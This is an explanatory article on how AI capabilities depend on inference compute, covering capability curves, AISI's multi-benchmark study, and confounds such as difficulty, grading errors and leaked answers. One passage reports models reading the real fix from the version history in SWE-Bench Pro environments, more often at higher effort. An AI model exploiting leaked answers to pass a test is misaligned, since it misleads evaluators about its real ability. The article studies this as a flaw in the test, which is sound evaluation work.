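# How much different AI capabilities depend on inference compute

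## What does it mean for a capability to depend on inference compute?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well and completes practice tasks. The weights then stay fixed, and people use the model to answer questions, write software or operate a computer. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses for a task. For years, developers improved their models mainly by spending more on training. Since late 2024, they have also improved results by letting a trained model compute for longer on each task, which researchers call test-time scaling.

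Extra inference compute improves some capabilities much more than others. In 2024, a hundredfold increase took one model from failing most problems in a mathematics contest to solving most of them, while a 64-fold increase barely changed the same model's score on biology questions. This matters to evaluators because a test that stops a model early may understate its abilities. It also matters for proposals to make AI safer by limiting the compute a model may use, since such a limit would restrict some abilities but not others.

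### What a token costs

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. A page of English contains several hundred. To write, the model passes the latest token through its weights, combines it with stored results from the earlier text, produces one more token, and repeats. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token, and these are called the active weights. Each active weight contributes one multiplication and one addition, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), so a model with N active weights performs about 2N operations per token. A model with 50 billion active weights therefore performs about 100 billion operations for every token, whether it is a comma or part of a key step in a proof.

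The compute needed per token rises gradually as the text gets longer, because the model also compares each new token with the earlier ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a formula for the compute used by the weights and by these comparisons. In a standard design whose internal vectors have 8,000 entries, the formula implies that the comparisons use as much compute as the weights once the text reaches about 96,000 tokens, so a token written at that point takes twice as much compute as one at the start.

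Token counts can also overstate the computation used. A model that works in many steps takes in its whole history again at each step, but the hardware mostly reuses stored results. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that most input tokens in its multi-step tests were such re-reads. Anthropic, which developed the tested model, sold them at a fortieth of the price of fresh input. Ten times the tokens is therefore only roughly ten times the computation, and a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Evaluators can also measure budgets in operations, time or money, but budgets here are in tokens unless stated otherwise.

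Training takes more operations per token, about 6N, because the developer's software must also work out how to change each weight. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* puts the training data of modern models at around 10 trillion tokens. Training the 50-billion-weight model on that much data would take 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A task that uses a million tokens takes 10¹⁷ operations, so the training run uses as much compute as about thirty million such tasks.

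A developer pays for training once but pays for longer inference with every use, as the philosopher Toby Ord stresses in *How Well Does RL Scale?* To some extent, one can replace the other. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million inference tokens to score 70%, while models with ten times the training needed 111,000. These token counts differ by a factor of 14, although Ruiloba Portilla reports that one order of magnitude of training replaces 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference, a factor of 25. The substitution has a limit, because the less-trained models stopped improving past some number of tokens.

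### Ways of spending more

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to have the model write out its reasoning before it answers. The model does only a fixed amount of computation per token, so a problem with many dependent steps needs many tokens, and the model can use each written step to work out the next. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which the company trained to reason at length by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts). OpenAI now lists o1 as deprecated, but the method became standard. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, notes that each model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family has five or six effort settings. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that such a setting controls how much total work the model does, so at low effort it may skip a file or not run tests.

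A second way is to make several independent attempts at the same task and then select one answer. If the answers are short enough to match, a majority vote can select it. Otherwise, a verifier such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model can choose. OpenAI reported o1's results with both methods on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question contest for strong American high-school students. The model averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring model chose among 1,000 attempts.

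Researchers often report the result of repeated attempts as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a model solves a task with probability p each time, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 10% chance per attempt becomes 65% over ten. To estimate it from n recorded attempts of which c succeeded, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

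where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the record are all failures. Putting the observed success rate into the simpler formula gives results that are consistently too low.

With more attempts, the average success rate over many tasks can change quite differently from the success rate on a single task. Suppose a model has a 20% chance on half of the tasks in a test and no chance on the rest. Its average for one attempt is 10%, as before, but ten attempts now give about 45%, and the average can't exceed 50% however many attempts the model makes. Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the correct attempt. Without a reliable checker, the benefit of extra attempts depends on how much better the model is at judging answers than at producing them, which researchers call the generation–verification gap.

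The third way, which uses the most compute, is a long run with tools. The software around the model, called a harness, lets it run commands, see the results and continue. Because a model can hold only so much text at once, the harness periodically replaces the older part with a summary. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens, which let single attempts run to between 5 and 30 million tokens on their main tests. Their token budgets count everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning.

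Serial scaling uses extra compute to make one attempt longer, and parallel scaling uses it to make several separate attempts. With a fixed total, more of one means less of the other. Ten attempts of a million tokens each will all fail on a task that needs three million in one stretch, but a single run of ten million may use nine million of them building on an early mistake. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) chose the method for each competition mathematics problem according to its difficulty. They needed only about a quarter as much compute to match the usual approach, which samples many answers and keeps the one a verifier scores highest. How much a score rises with compute therefore depends on the method as well as the model.

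### The capability curve

A model's capability curve plots its score on a set of tasks against the inference compute it is allowed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wants evaluators to report this curve instead of a single score. AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out that if the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

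There are two common ways to draw a curve of performance against inference compute. One is to run the model separately at each setting, as Artificial Analysis did with the five effort settings of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The other, used by McFadyen and colleagues, is to give every attempt a large token budget and record the token count at which its best answer first appeared. For pass-or-fail tasks, the curve's value at any smaller budget is the share of attempts that had succeeded by that point. This second kind of curve can never fall, even if the model later abandons a correct answer. It also somewhat overstates performance. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, in runs where the model wasn't told whether it was right, scores dropped on most of their tests.

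The horizontal axis is nearly always logarithmic, with each equal step to the right multiplying compute by ten, so it is natural to state a slope as points gained per tenfold increase. The logarithmic scale also makes the results look more impressive. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that a straight line on such a chart means compute must grow exponentially for steady progress.

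OpenAI made the idea famous with two charts published with o1 in September 2024. They show accuracy on the AIME against compute, one for reinforcement learning and one for inference, and in both the points rise in a nearly straight line. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord reads the inference chart as a climb from roughly 20% to 80% for 100 times the compute, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, each further ten points takes slightly more than twice the compute. The training chart has about half the slope.

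A gain of 30 points per tenfold increase is not typical of everything a model does. A table at the end of OpenAI's announcement suggests that competition mathematics was a favourable case. The vote among 64 attempts that added nine points on the AIME added less than one on GPQA Diamond (77.3% to 78.0%), and the score on the biology questions within it fell from 69.2% to 68.4%. A more recent curve is also much shallower. Claude Fable 5.1 used 11 times as many output tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, and its score on Artificial Analysis's general index rose from 58 to 66. That is just under 8 points per tenfold increase, but the index averages several benchmarks and could easily include some steep curves and some flat ones.

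No curve rises for ever, if only because scores stop at 100%. The part where more compute adds almost nothing is the plateau, and it may begin well below 100%. McFadyen and colleagues use a simple rule to detect one. They take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and convert it into points per tenfold:

g = [score(cap) − score(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

If g is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than a third of a point, they count the remaining growth as weak.

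A plateau found in this way may not be permanent, or even real. A time limit or a cap on the number of steps can flatten a curve that would otherwise keep rising. Training can also affect where a plateau appears. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes methods that help only up to the most compute per task used in training from methods that keep helping beyond it, and argues that the second kind is recent and likely to improve. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among the models released in every half-year examined, but the budget at which scores peaked grew over time on most benchmarks.

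### What a cap removes

Suppose a rule or a price limits every attempt to one million tokens. The invented figures below show the effect on two capabilities of the same model.

| Tokens allowed per task | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability A | 5% | 15% | 40% | 65% | 80% |
| Capability B | 55% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

At the cap, A's score is still rising by 25 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The cap therefore lowers A's score by 25 points for anyone who would have spent ten million tokens, and by 40 for anyone who would have spent a hundred million. It doesn't lower B's score, even though B's is higher. A cap would lower B's score only if it were below 100,000 tokens, and even at 10,000 B would keep most of its score.

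A curve can also be flat at the cap because performance is still at zero, which makes such a table easy to misread. None of the models that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert around 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. The completion rate would be zero at both one million and two million tokens, which would look like a plateau, but a cap there would remove the whole capability.

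With that exception, a cap limits a capability only if its curve is still rising at the cap. We can find out which real capabilities look like A and which look like B only by measuring them, preferably with the same models and budgets on very different kinds of task.

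## How far do the gains differ when the same models are tested on different tasks?

In a study published in June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI ran six models in one harness on five benchmarks covering mathematics, expert knowledge, software and medicine, and added results AISI had already collected on two sets of cyberattack tasks. When they raised the token budget above the level evaluators usually allow, scores rose by about 12 percentage points on difficult mathematics and on expert questions, but by only 0.3 points on medical advice. The gains also depended on how the models used the extra tokens. Some of the flat curves may be due more to the tests than to the domains.

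### The set-up

The six models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The cyber results cover ten models on one test and five on the other. Some models appear in more than one set of results, so there are twelve different models in all.

On three of the main benchmarks, the model can run commands and Python code and see the results. On TerminalBench, it does practical tasks at a command line. On SWE-Bench Pro, it changes the code of real software projects, and tests check the changes. On FrontierMath, it solves expert-level mathematics problems and submits a short program that returns the answer.

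The model has no tools on the other two benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions from many disciplines. McFadyen and colleagues left out the multiple-choice questions because a model with many tries could work through the options. They used only the hard conversations from HealthBench. The model replies to a question about health, and a judge model scores the reply against criteria that physicians wrote.

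The cyber tests are 71 capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones, the 20-hour simulated attack. In each capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The Last Ones takes 32 steps, starting outside a company's network and ending with the data in its protected database.

Each model made five attempts at every task in each of two conditions. In both, it could submit an answer and then refine it or try something different, up to 999 times. In one condition, the harness reported whether each answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other, the harness confirmed only that the answer had been saved. To stop models from repeating themselves for millions of tokens, a judge model ended an attempt when three or more answers in a row meant the same thing. The cyber models always received feedback on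 whether they had succeeded.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at a typical published budget with the score at their own, much higher cap. Many evaluators limit time or steps instead of tokens, so for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues estimated how many tokens their own runs had used by the point where such a limit would have applied. They started the comparison from the most generous limit. The last column below gives each gain in points per tenfold increase.

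| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Cap | Increase | Gain in points | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 | about 1 |
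| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam have wide margins of error, ±11.0 and ±10.4 points. The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points is especially uncertain because it was measured on 12 problems, so it amounts to less than one and a half extra problems per model. These problems are also public, and some may have been in the newer models' training data.

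TerminalBench appears to gain little from more inference compute mainly because the comparison starts so close to the cap. Its score was still rising by about 9 points per tenfold increase in tokens, though this rate is rough because it comes from a short range. In a longer comparison from the same work, AISI found that scores on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 22% between 1 million and 5 million. These must be relative increases, since the exam score gained only 11.9 points over the whole range from 64,000 tokens. Software work therefore does gain from inference compute, but evaluators already allow enough to capture most of the gain.

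By contrast, HealthBench scores barely rose with a 625-fold increase in budget, even though its usual budget is the smallest of the five and so left the most room for gains.

### Which curves were still rising

McFadyen and colleagues set the threshold for a plateau at a gain of one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that rule, all six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, and all ten tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million.

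On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seems to have reached the limit of its ability. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, apparently levelled off because it was already completing a high share of the steps.

Results were more mixed on three of the main benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, every model gained past the usual 64,000 tokens, but without feedback only Opus 4.6 was still gaining at 5 million tokens. There was no clear pattern on SWE-Bench Pro, where some models were just above the threshold in one condition and below it in the other. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models had levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

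Some of the gains on cyber tasks appear only at large token budgets. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier report by AISI and the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average, and every run cost less than $60.

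A benchmark's average score can rise smoothly with the token budget even when success on each task rises much more abruptly. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, looked at tasks one at a time and found that the number of tokens needed to solve a given task varies little, on a logarithmic scale, between successful runs. A model's chance of solving the task therefore stays near zero until the budget approaches that number, then rises steeply. Different tasks need very different numbers of tokens, so each increase in the budget lets the model solve a few more, and the average rises steadily. On this account, the slope for a domain depends partly on which tasks the benchmark's makers chose, and it is hard to predict from a model's results at small budgets which new tasks it will solve at large ones.

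### When the test flattens the curve

McFadyen and colleagues warn that weak gains reflect their protocol and don't prove that a domain can't benefit from more compute. They used one simple harness, and a better one might have used tokens that theirs wasted. For HealthBench, they suggest that the models may lack the necessary knowledge, that the judge model may not give better replies higher scores, or that the harness may not suit the task.

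Without feedback, every HealthBench attempt ended before using up its 10 million tokens because the model kept giving the same answer. The long flat part of the curve is therefore due to models soon no longer changing their answers, and we can't tell from it what millions of tokens of further work would have achieved. The newer models also scored hardly any better than the older ones on HealthBench, although they did better on every other benchmark. This makes a problem with the scoring more plausible, but six models are too few to be sure.

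The same stopping rule ended 92% to 98% of the attempts without feedback on SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench, about a third of such attempts ran out of tokens, which fits with the benchmark's curve still rising at the token cap.

Faulty tasks can also make the gains from inference compute look smaller. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, the version the AISI researchers used, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Some tests rejected valid solutions, and some tasks relied on software packages or web pages that had changed since release. After the tests were repaired, agents' success rates on five tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50%. Before the repairs, extra inference compute could hardly have raised the scores on those five tasks, however well the models used it.

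Time limits also affect scores. In the repaired benchmark, more than half of the failed attempts had run out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, than in a simpler one called Terminus-2, but most of the difference disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. The simpler harness had mainly made the models slower, which looked like a lack of ability under a fixed time limit.

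The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a curve can also be flat because the tasks are all too easy or all too hard for the model. Differences in difficulty can therefore look like differences between domains.

### More answers or more attempts

The ranking of benchmarks by gain changes when models use the extra compute to answer again. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the success rate rose between a model's first answer and the end of the attempt, with and without feedback. They also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones using the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

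| Benchmark | Further answers, no feedback | Further answers, with feedback | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | +8.4 | +12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |

FrontierMath gained the most per tenfold increase in the budget but the least from further answers, presumably because models did most of their useful work before they first submitted anything. HealthBench showed the opposite pattern. Models reached 90% of their gain from further answers by the third answer, and several short replies probably fit into the usual 16,000 tokens. Revising a reply can therefore help even though the curve is flat beyond 16,000 tokens. For this comparison, a HealthBench reply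 was counted as a success if it scored above the median of 0.38, so these figures can't be compared with the 0.3-point gain in the earlier table.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain built up over 12 or 13 answers. Each call to the model allowed at most 16,000 tokens of reasoning, the length at which accuracy on this exam had peaked in earlier tests, so the extra millions of tokens went mostly into a series of fairly short attempts. Telling the model whether its answers were right helped most on this exam, raising the gain from 9.3 to 25.2 points. This feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success on only one other benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. A user who asks an open expert question usually can't give such feedback, so the 9.3-point gain is closer to ordinary use. Even that figure counts correct answers that the model later abandoned.

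Making ten separate attempts helped a great deal on the two benchmarks without tools but only a little on the other three. Ten attempts beat a single attempt only above a minimum total budget, which was about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and about 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-Bench Pro, the minimum was at least 23 million, because each attempt needs a couple of million tokens to make meaningful progress.

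The measured gain from ten attempts on HealthBench is probably too high, because the scores from the judge model, GPT-4o-mini, were noisy. They typically differed by about 0.24 from the consensus of two stronger models, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. When one pass in ten attempts is enough, a single generous error can turn a failure into a success, and more attempts provide more chances for one. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel because they are as often too harsh as too generous, but that would apply to an average score, not to whether any of ten attempts passes. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable, since the same judge wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers.

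For long jobs with tools, there may still be a point where starting again is better than carrying on. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) covers four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and rates their results on the Elo scale used for chess players. If one side makes ten times as many independent attempts as the other, the odds that it has the best result are ten to one. Those odds equal a 400-point Elo lead, so repeated sampling gains 400 points for each tenfold increase in attempts. The agents' long runs kept improving over the whole range of budgets, but their gain per tenfold increase peaked and then declined, until they no longer had an advantage over separate attempts.

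### What newer models do with the same budget

Newer models usually score higher at large budgets, and McFadyen and colleagues separated three possible reasons. A model's reach is the share of tasks that it solves in at least two attempts, which excludes single lucky successes. Its reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach, and its efficiency is how few output tokens it needs to solve them. A model that solves the same 40 tasks as its predecessor, but in nine attempts out of ten instead of five, has become more reliable without extending its reach.

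Most of the progress came from reach and reliability. From the oldest model to the newest, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the capture-the-flag tasks, 25 on TerminalBench, 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, 10 on HealthBench and less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on all of them except HealthBench. FrontierMath again showed the largest change, but this result is based on only 12 problems.

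Token efficiency improved less evenly across benchmarks. The newest models needed only about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest to solve a capture-the-flag task, about half as many on HealthBench, and two-thirds as many on TerminalBench. Token use did not clearly change on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models also take on harder tasks, which need more tokens, and this could hide some of the savings. But McFadyen and colleagues found much the same pattern when they looked only at tasks that every model could solve.

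The differences between domains are growing as models improve. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, where the curves were already steep, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens than older ones did. On the other three benchmarks in this analysis, where the curves were shallower, the slope had little to do with a model's age. AISI describes the same change in cyber tasks. Until about November 2025, many models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from a mistake, so a larger budget mostly added cost.

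These figures are averages, and AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Newer models also gain less than older ones from making ten separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the four most recent models did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one.

### Earlier comparisons

The gains already differed widely between tasks before models could work for millions of tokens. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a 2025 Microsoft Research study by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, tested nine models on eight kinds of reasoning problem. Four were conventional models that write fairly short answers, and five had been trained to reason at length. The table gives the average accuracy of one OpenAI model of each type.

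| Task | GPT-4o (conventional) | o1 (reasoning) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a set of logical conditions (3SAT) | 13.0% | 88.9% | 75.9 |
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2025) | 7.3% | 73.3% | 66.0 |
| Finding a meeting time under constraints | 27.9% | 86.1% | 58.2 |
| Olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH) | 26.9% | 67.5% | 40.6 |
| Finding the shortest route through a set of points | 10.2% | 45.8% | 35.6 |
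| Questions about a maze | 45.1% | 80.0% | 34.9 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 48.1% | 76.7% | 28.6 |
| Working out positions on a described map | 66.4% | 83.8% | 17.4 |

The two models differ in their training as well as in how much they write, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of inference compute. The three tasks with the highest starting scores are multiple choice, which gives credit for guessing and leaves less room to improve. Even so, the differences are large, and the largest is on a purely logical problem.

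Balachandran and colleagues also tried to close the gap by giving the conventional models several attempts and a perfect checker, so that a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. With five attempts, GPT-4o solved 74.2% of the science questions, close to the 77.7% that the best reasoning model averaged with one attempt. On the logical problems, GPT-4o solved only 35.1% with five attempts, compared with 96.1% for the best reasoning model.

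The gains also depended on difficulty within a single kind of task. With many more attempts, GPT-4o went from 42% to 95% on easy versions of the shortest-route problem, while its score on hard versions barely changed. Higher token use didn't always go with higher accuracy. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but scored slightly lower (56.0% against 58.7%). The reasoning models also used more tokens on GPQA's chemistry and biology questions than on its physics questions, but were less accurate on them.

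Earlier studies compared how well a model did when asked to answer at once and when asked to reason step by step first. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 of these comparisons from 110 papers in *To CoT or not to CoT?* Step-by-step reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracing a path through a graph, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

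The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same division. Scores on common-sense questions and reading comprehension barely improved. On MMLU, a broad exam that covers dozens of school and university subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

Sprague and colleagues traced the benefit mainly to carrying out a calculation, and less to planning it. Results were better when a model wrote a formal plan and passed it to a separate solver program than when it worked through the steps itself. The models in their study answered in a single response, usually without tools. The later agents could run a command, read the error and try something else, and their gains extended beyond mathematics and logic. All ten models on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, although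 much of the work in those tasks is probing an unfamiliar system to find out how it behaves. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the subject of a task may matter less than whether the model can use more tokens productively, such as by searching further, revising its work or testing it.

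## How much of the difference between domains is really a difference in difficulty?

A good part of the difference between domains is a difference in difficulty. Extra compute raises a score most when the model already succeeds about half the time, and hardly at all when it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Two benchmarks can therefore show very different gains even if a model uses extra compute equally well on both. In AISI's results, difficult mathematics appears to gain more than software, but the gap disappears when both start from the same token budget. Contest mathematics still seems to gain more than graduate-level science questions, though, and difficulty can't explain why scores on medical advice stay flat as compute increases.

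### Equal sensitivity, unequal gains

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 95% chance means odds of 19. Suppose every tenfold increase in inference compute multiplies a model's odds by e, or about 2.7.

| Score before | Odds before | Odds after | Score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.027 | 2.7% | 1.7 |
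| 50% | 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23 |
| 95% | 19 | 52 | 98% | 3 |

The sensitivity to compute is identical in all three rows, yet the middle score gains about fourteen times as many points as the lowest one. This is the logistic model, in which the chance of success p depends on the compute C as follows:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + s · log₁₀ C − d.

Here a is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the task and s is the sensitivity to compute. The slope of the capability curve is s · p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. Comparisons between domains should compare s, but a gain in points depends on both s and the starting score.

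Exam designers use models of this kind, known as item response theory, to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) fitted one to 6,612 saved versions of small language models and 37,682 questions. Ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, as the formula assumes.

For inference compute, the formula is only an approximation, and it fails badly for repeated attempts. With independent attempts and a perfect checker, ten attempts raise a 1% chance of success to 9.6% and a 50% chance to 99.9%. The odds rise about tenfold in the first case and about a thousandfold in the second. So although odds are a better measure than percentage points, the domains being compared should still have similar starting scores.

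Two benchmarks with similar average scores can still gain very different amounts from the same improvement in odds, because difficulty may be spread differently across their tasks. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each task in half of a benchmark and a 95% chance on each task in the other half. Its average is 48%, and multiplying the odds of success on every task by e raises that average by only 2.4 percentage points. If the model had a 48% chance on every task, the same change would raise the average by more than 23 points.

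*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) classifies questions by the shape of their accuracy curves as easy, responsive, diminishing returns or hard. More than 90% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, were easy for the model tested, while the harder MATH benchmark contained a mix of all four groups. Someone who tested only GSM8K could therefore conclude that mathematics gains little from extra compute.

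### Where the measurement starts

The starting budget can affect the measured gain as much as the starting score does. McFadyen and colleagues measured the large gain on FrontierMath starting at 1 million tokens, but the small gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro starting at 7.3 million and 16 million. Some published evaluations of the software benchmarks stop at much smaller budgets, equivalent to about 932,000 tokens on TerminalBench and 473,000 on SWE-Bench Pro. Starting from those budgets would have made the software gains look far larger.

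AISI found that software scores rose 25% as tokens increased from 1 million to 10 million. This is probably a relative increase, like the 22% rise it found on Humanity's Last Exam. If so, the average software score rose by about 13 points. Working back from the final scores gives rough estimates for three kinds of task.

| Tasks | Token range | Score before | Score after | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by, per tenfold |
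|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (both benchmarks) | 1 to 10 million | 53% | 66% | 13 | 1.7 |
| FrontierMath | 1 to 10 million | 51% | 63% | 12 | 1.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1 to 5 million | 34% | 42% | 8 | 1.6 |

Software and difficult mathematics started from nearly the same score and gained nearly the same amount. The close match is partly luck, since the FrontierMath gain has a margin of error of 11 points. Still, these figures are not evidence that mathematics gained more than software. If the 25% were actually in points, software would have gained about twice as much as mathematics.

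Comparing benchmarks from the same starting number of tokens can be unfair. A million tokens is about 60 times the usual budget for HealthBench but only a sixteenth of the largest budget usually allowed on SWE-Bench Pro. It is fairer to start each benchmark at the budget where the model reaches a given success rate, and then multiply the compute by the same factor on every benchmark.

### Grading errors, guesses and leaked answers

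Grading errors usually make gains look smaller. If a grader mismarks 10% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, a true improvement of 20 points shows up as 16. Wrong answer keys and broken tests also cap the score. If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will level off near 95%, which looks like a limit on what compute can do.

Multiple-choice questions raise the bottom of the scale instead. With four options, a model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 40%, and one that knows 40% scores 55%. A 20-point gain in knowledge has become a 15-point gain in score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) handles this with a logistic curve that starts at the guessing rate c. The matching odds are

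(score − c) / (1 − score),

which in this example gives back the odds for knowing 20% and 40% of the answers.

Guessing inflates the apparent benefit of repeated attempts when a model has a perfect checker. In the study by Balachandran and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 74.2% of the GPQA Diamond science questions within five attempts. Each question has four options, so five independent blind guesses would solve 76% of them, and the result is therefore not evidence that repeated attempts help with science.

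Leaked answers can make a curve too flat or too steep. A model that memorised the answers during training can give them at the smallest budget, so its curve is high and flat. If the answers are in the test environment, a larger budget gives the model more chance to find them, which steepens the curve.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) measured the second effect on 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The original environment contains each project's version history, which can include the real fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at the highest setting tested. The researchers then removed the history and restricted internet access.

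Seven of their eight models have a low effort setting. Between that setting and the highest one tested, their scores rose by an average of 29 points in the original environment but only 11 in the corrected one, so more than half of the apparent benefit of extra effort came from a flaw in the test. Sol's gain of 15.9 points disappeared in the corrected environment. Each model tried each task only once per setting, so the figures for single models are imprecise, but at the highest setting all eight scored lower after the correction.

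### Difficulty within one subject

If difficulty matters this much, gains should also vary widely within a single subject. Snell and colleagues tested this on MATH in a 2024 paper, using PaLM 2-S*, a Google model now several generations old. They sampled 2,048 answers to each question and sorted the questions into five equal groups by the model's success rate. Then they compared ways of searching for a good answer, using between 4 and 256 samples per question.

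On the hardest fifth of the questions, no method made meaningful progress. On the next two fifths, beam search, which scores partial solutions and continues only the most promising ones, worked best. On the easiest two fifths, beam search got worse as it used more compute, probably because it found solutions that the scoring model rated too highly. For the hardest questions, using the compute to train a larger model was more effective.

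The model's own success rate on a MATH question was a better guide to whether extra compute would help than the difficulty level people had assigned to it. Whether a question is too hard therefore depends on the model. PaLM 2-S* made no progress on the hardest high-school competition problems, whereas all eight models that Sun and colleagues tested averaged above 90% on the 2026 AIME at their highest effort.

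A test that shows no gain on very hard tasks can't distinguish a tiny chance of success from none. If a model fails 500 attempts in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.6%. More compute might multiply that rate several times and still leave the measured score at zero.

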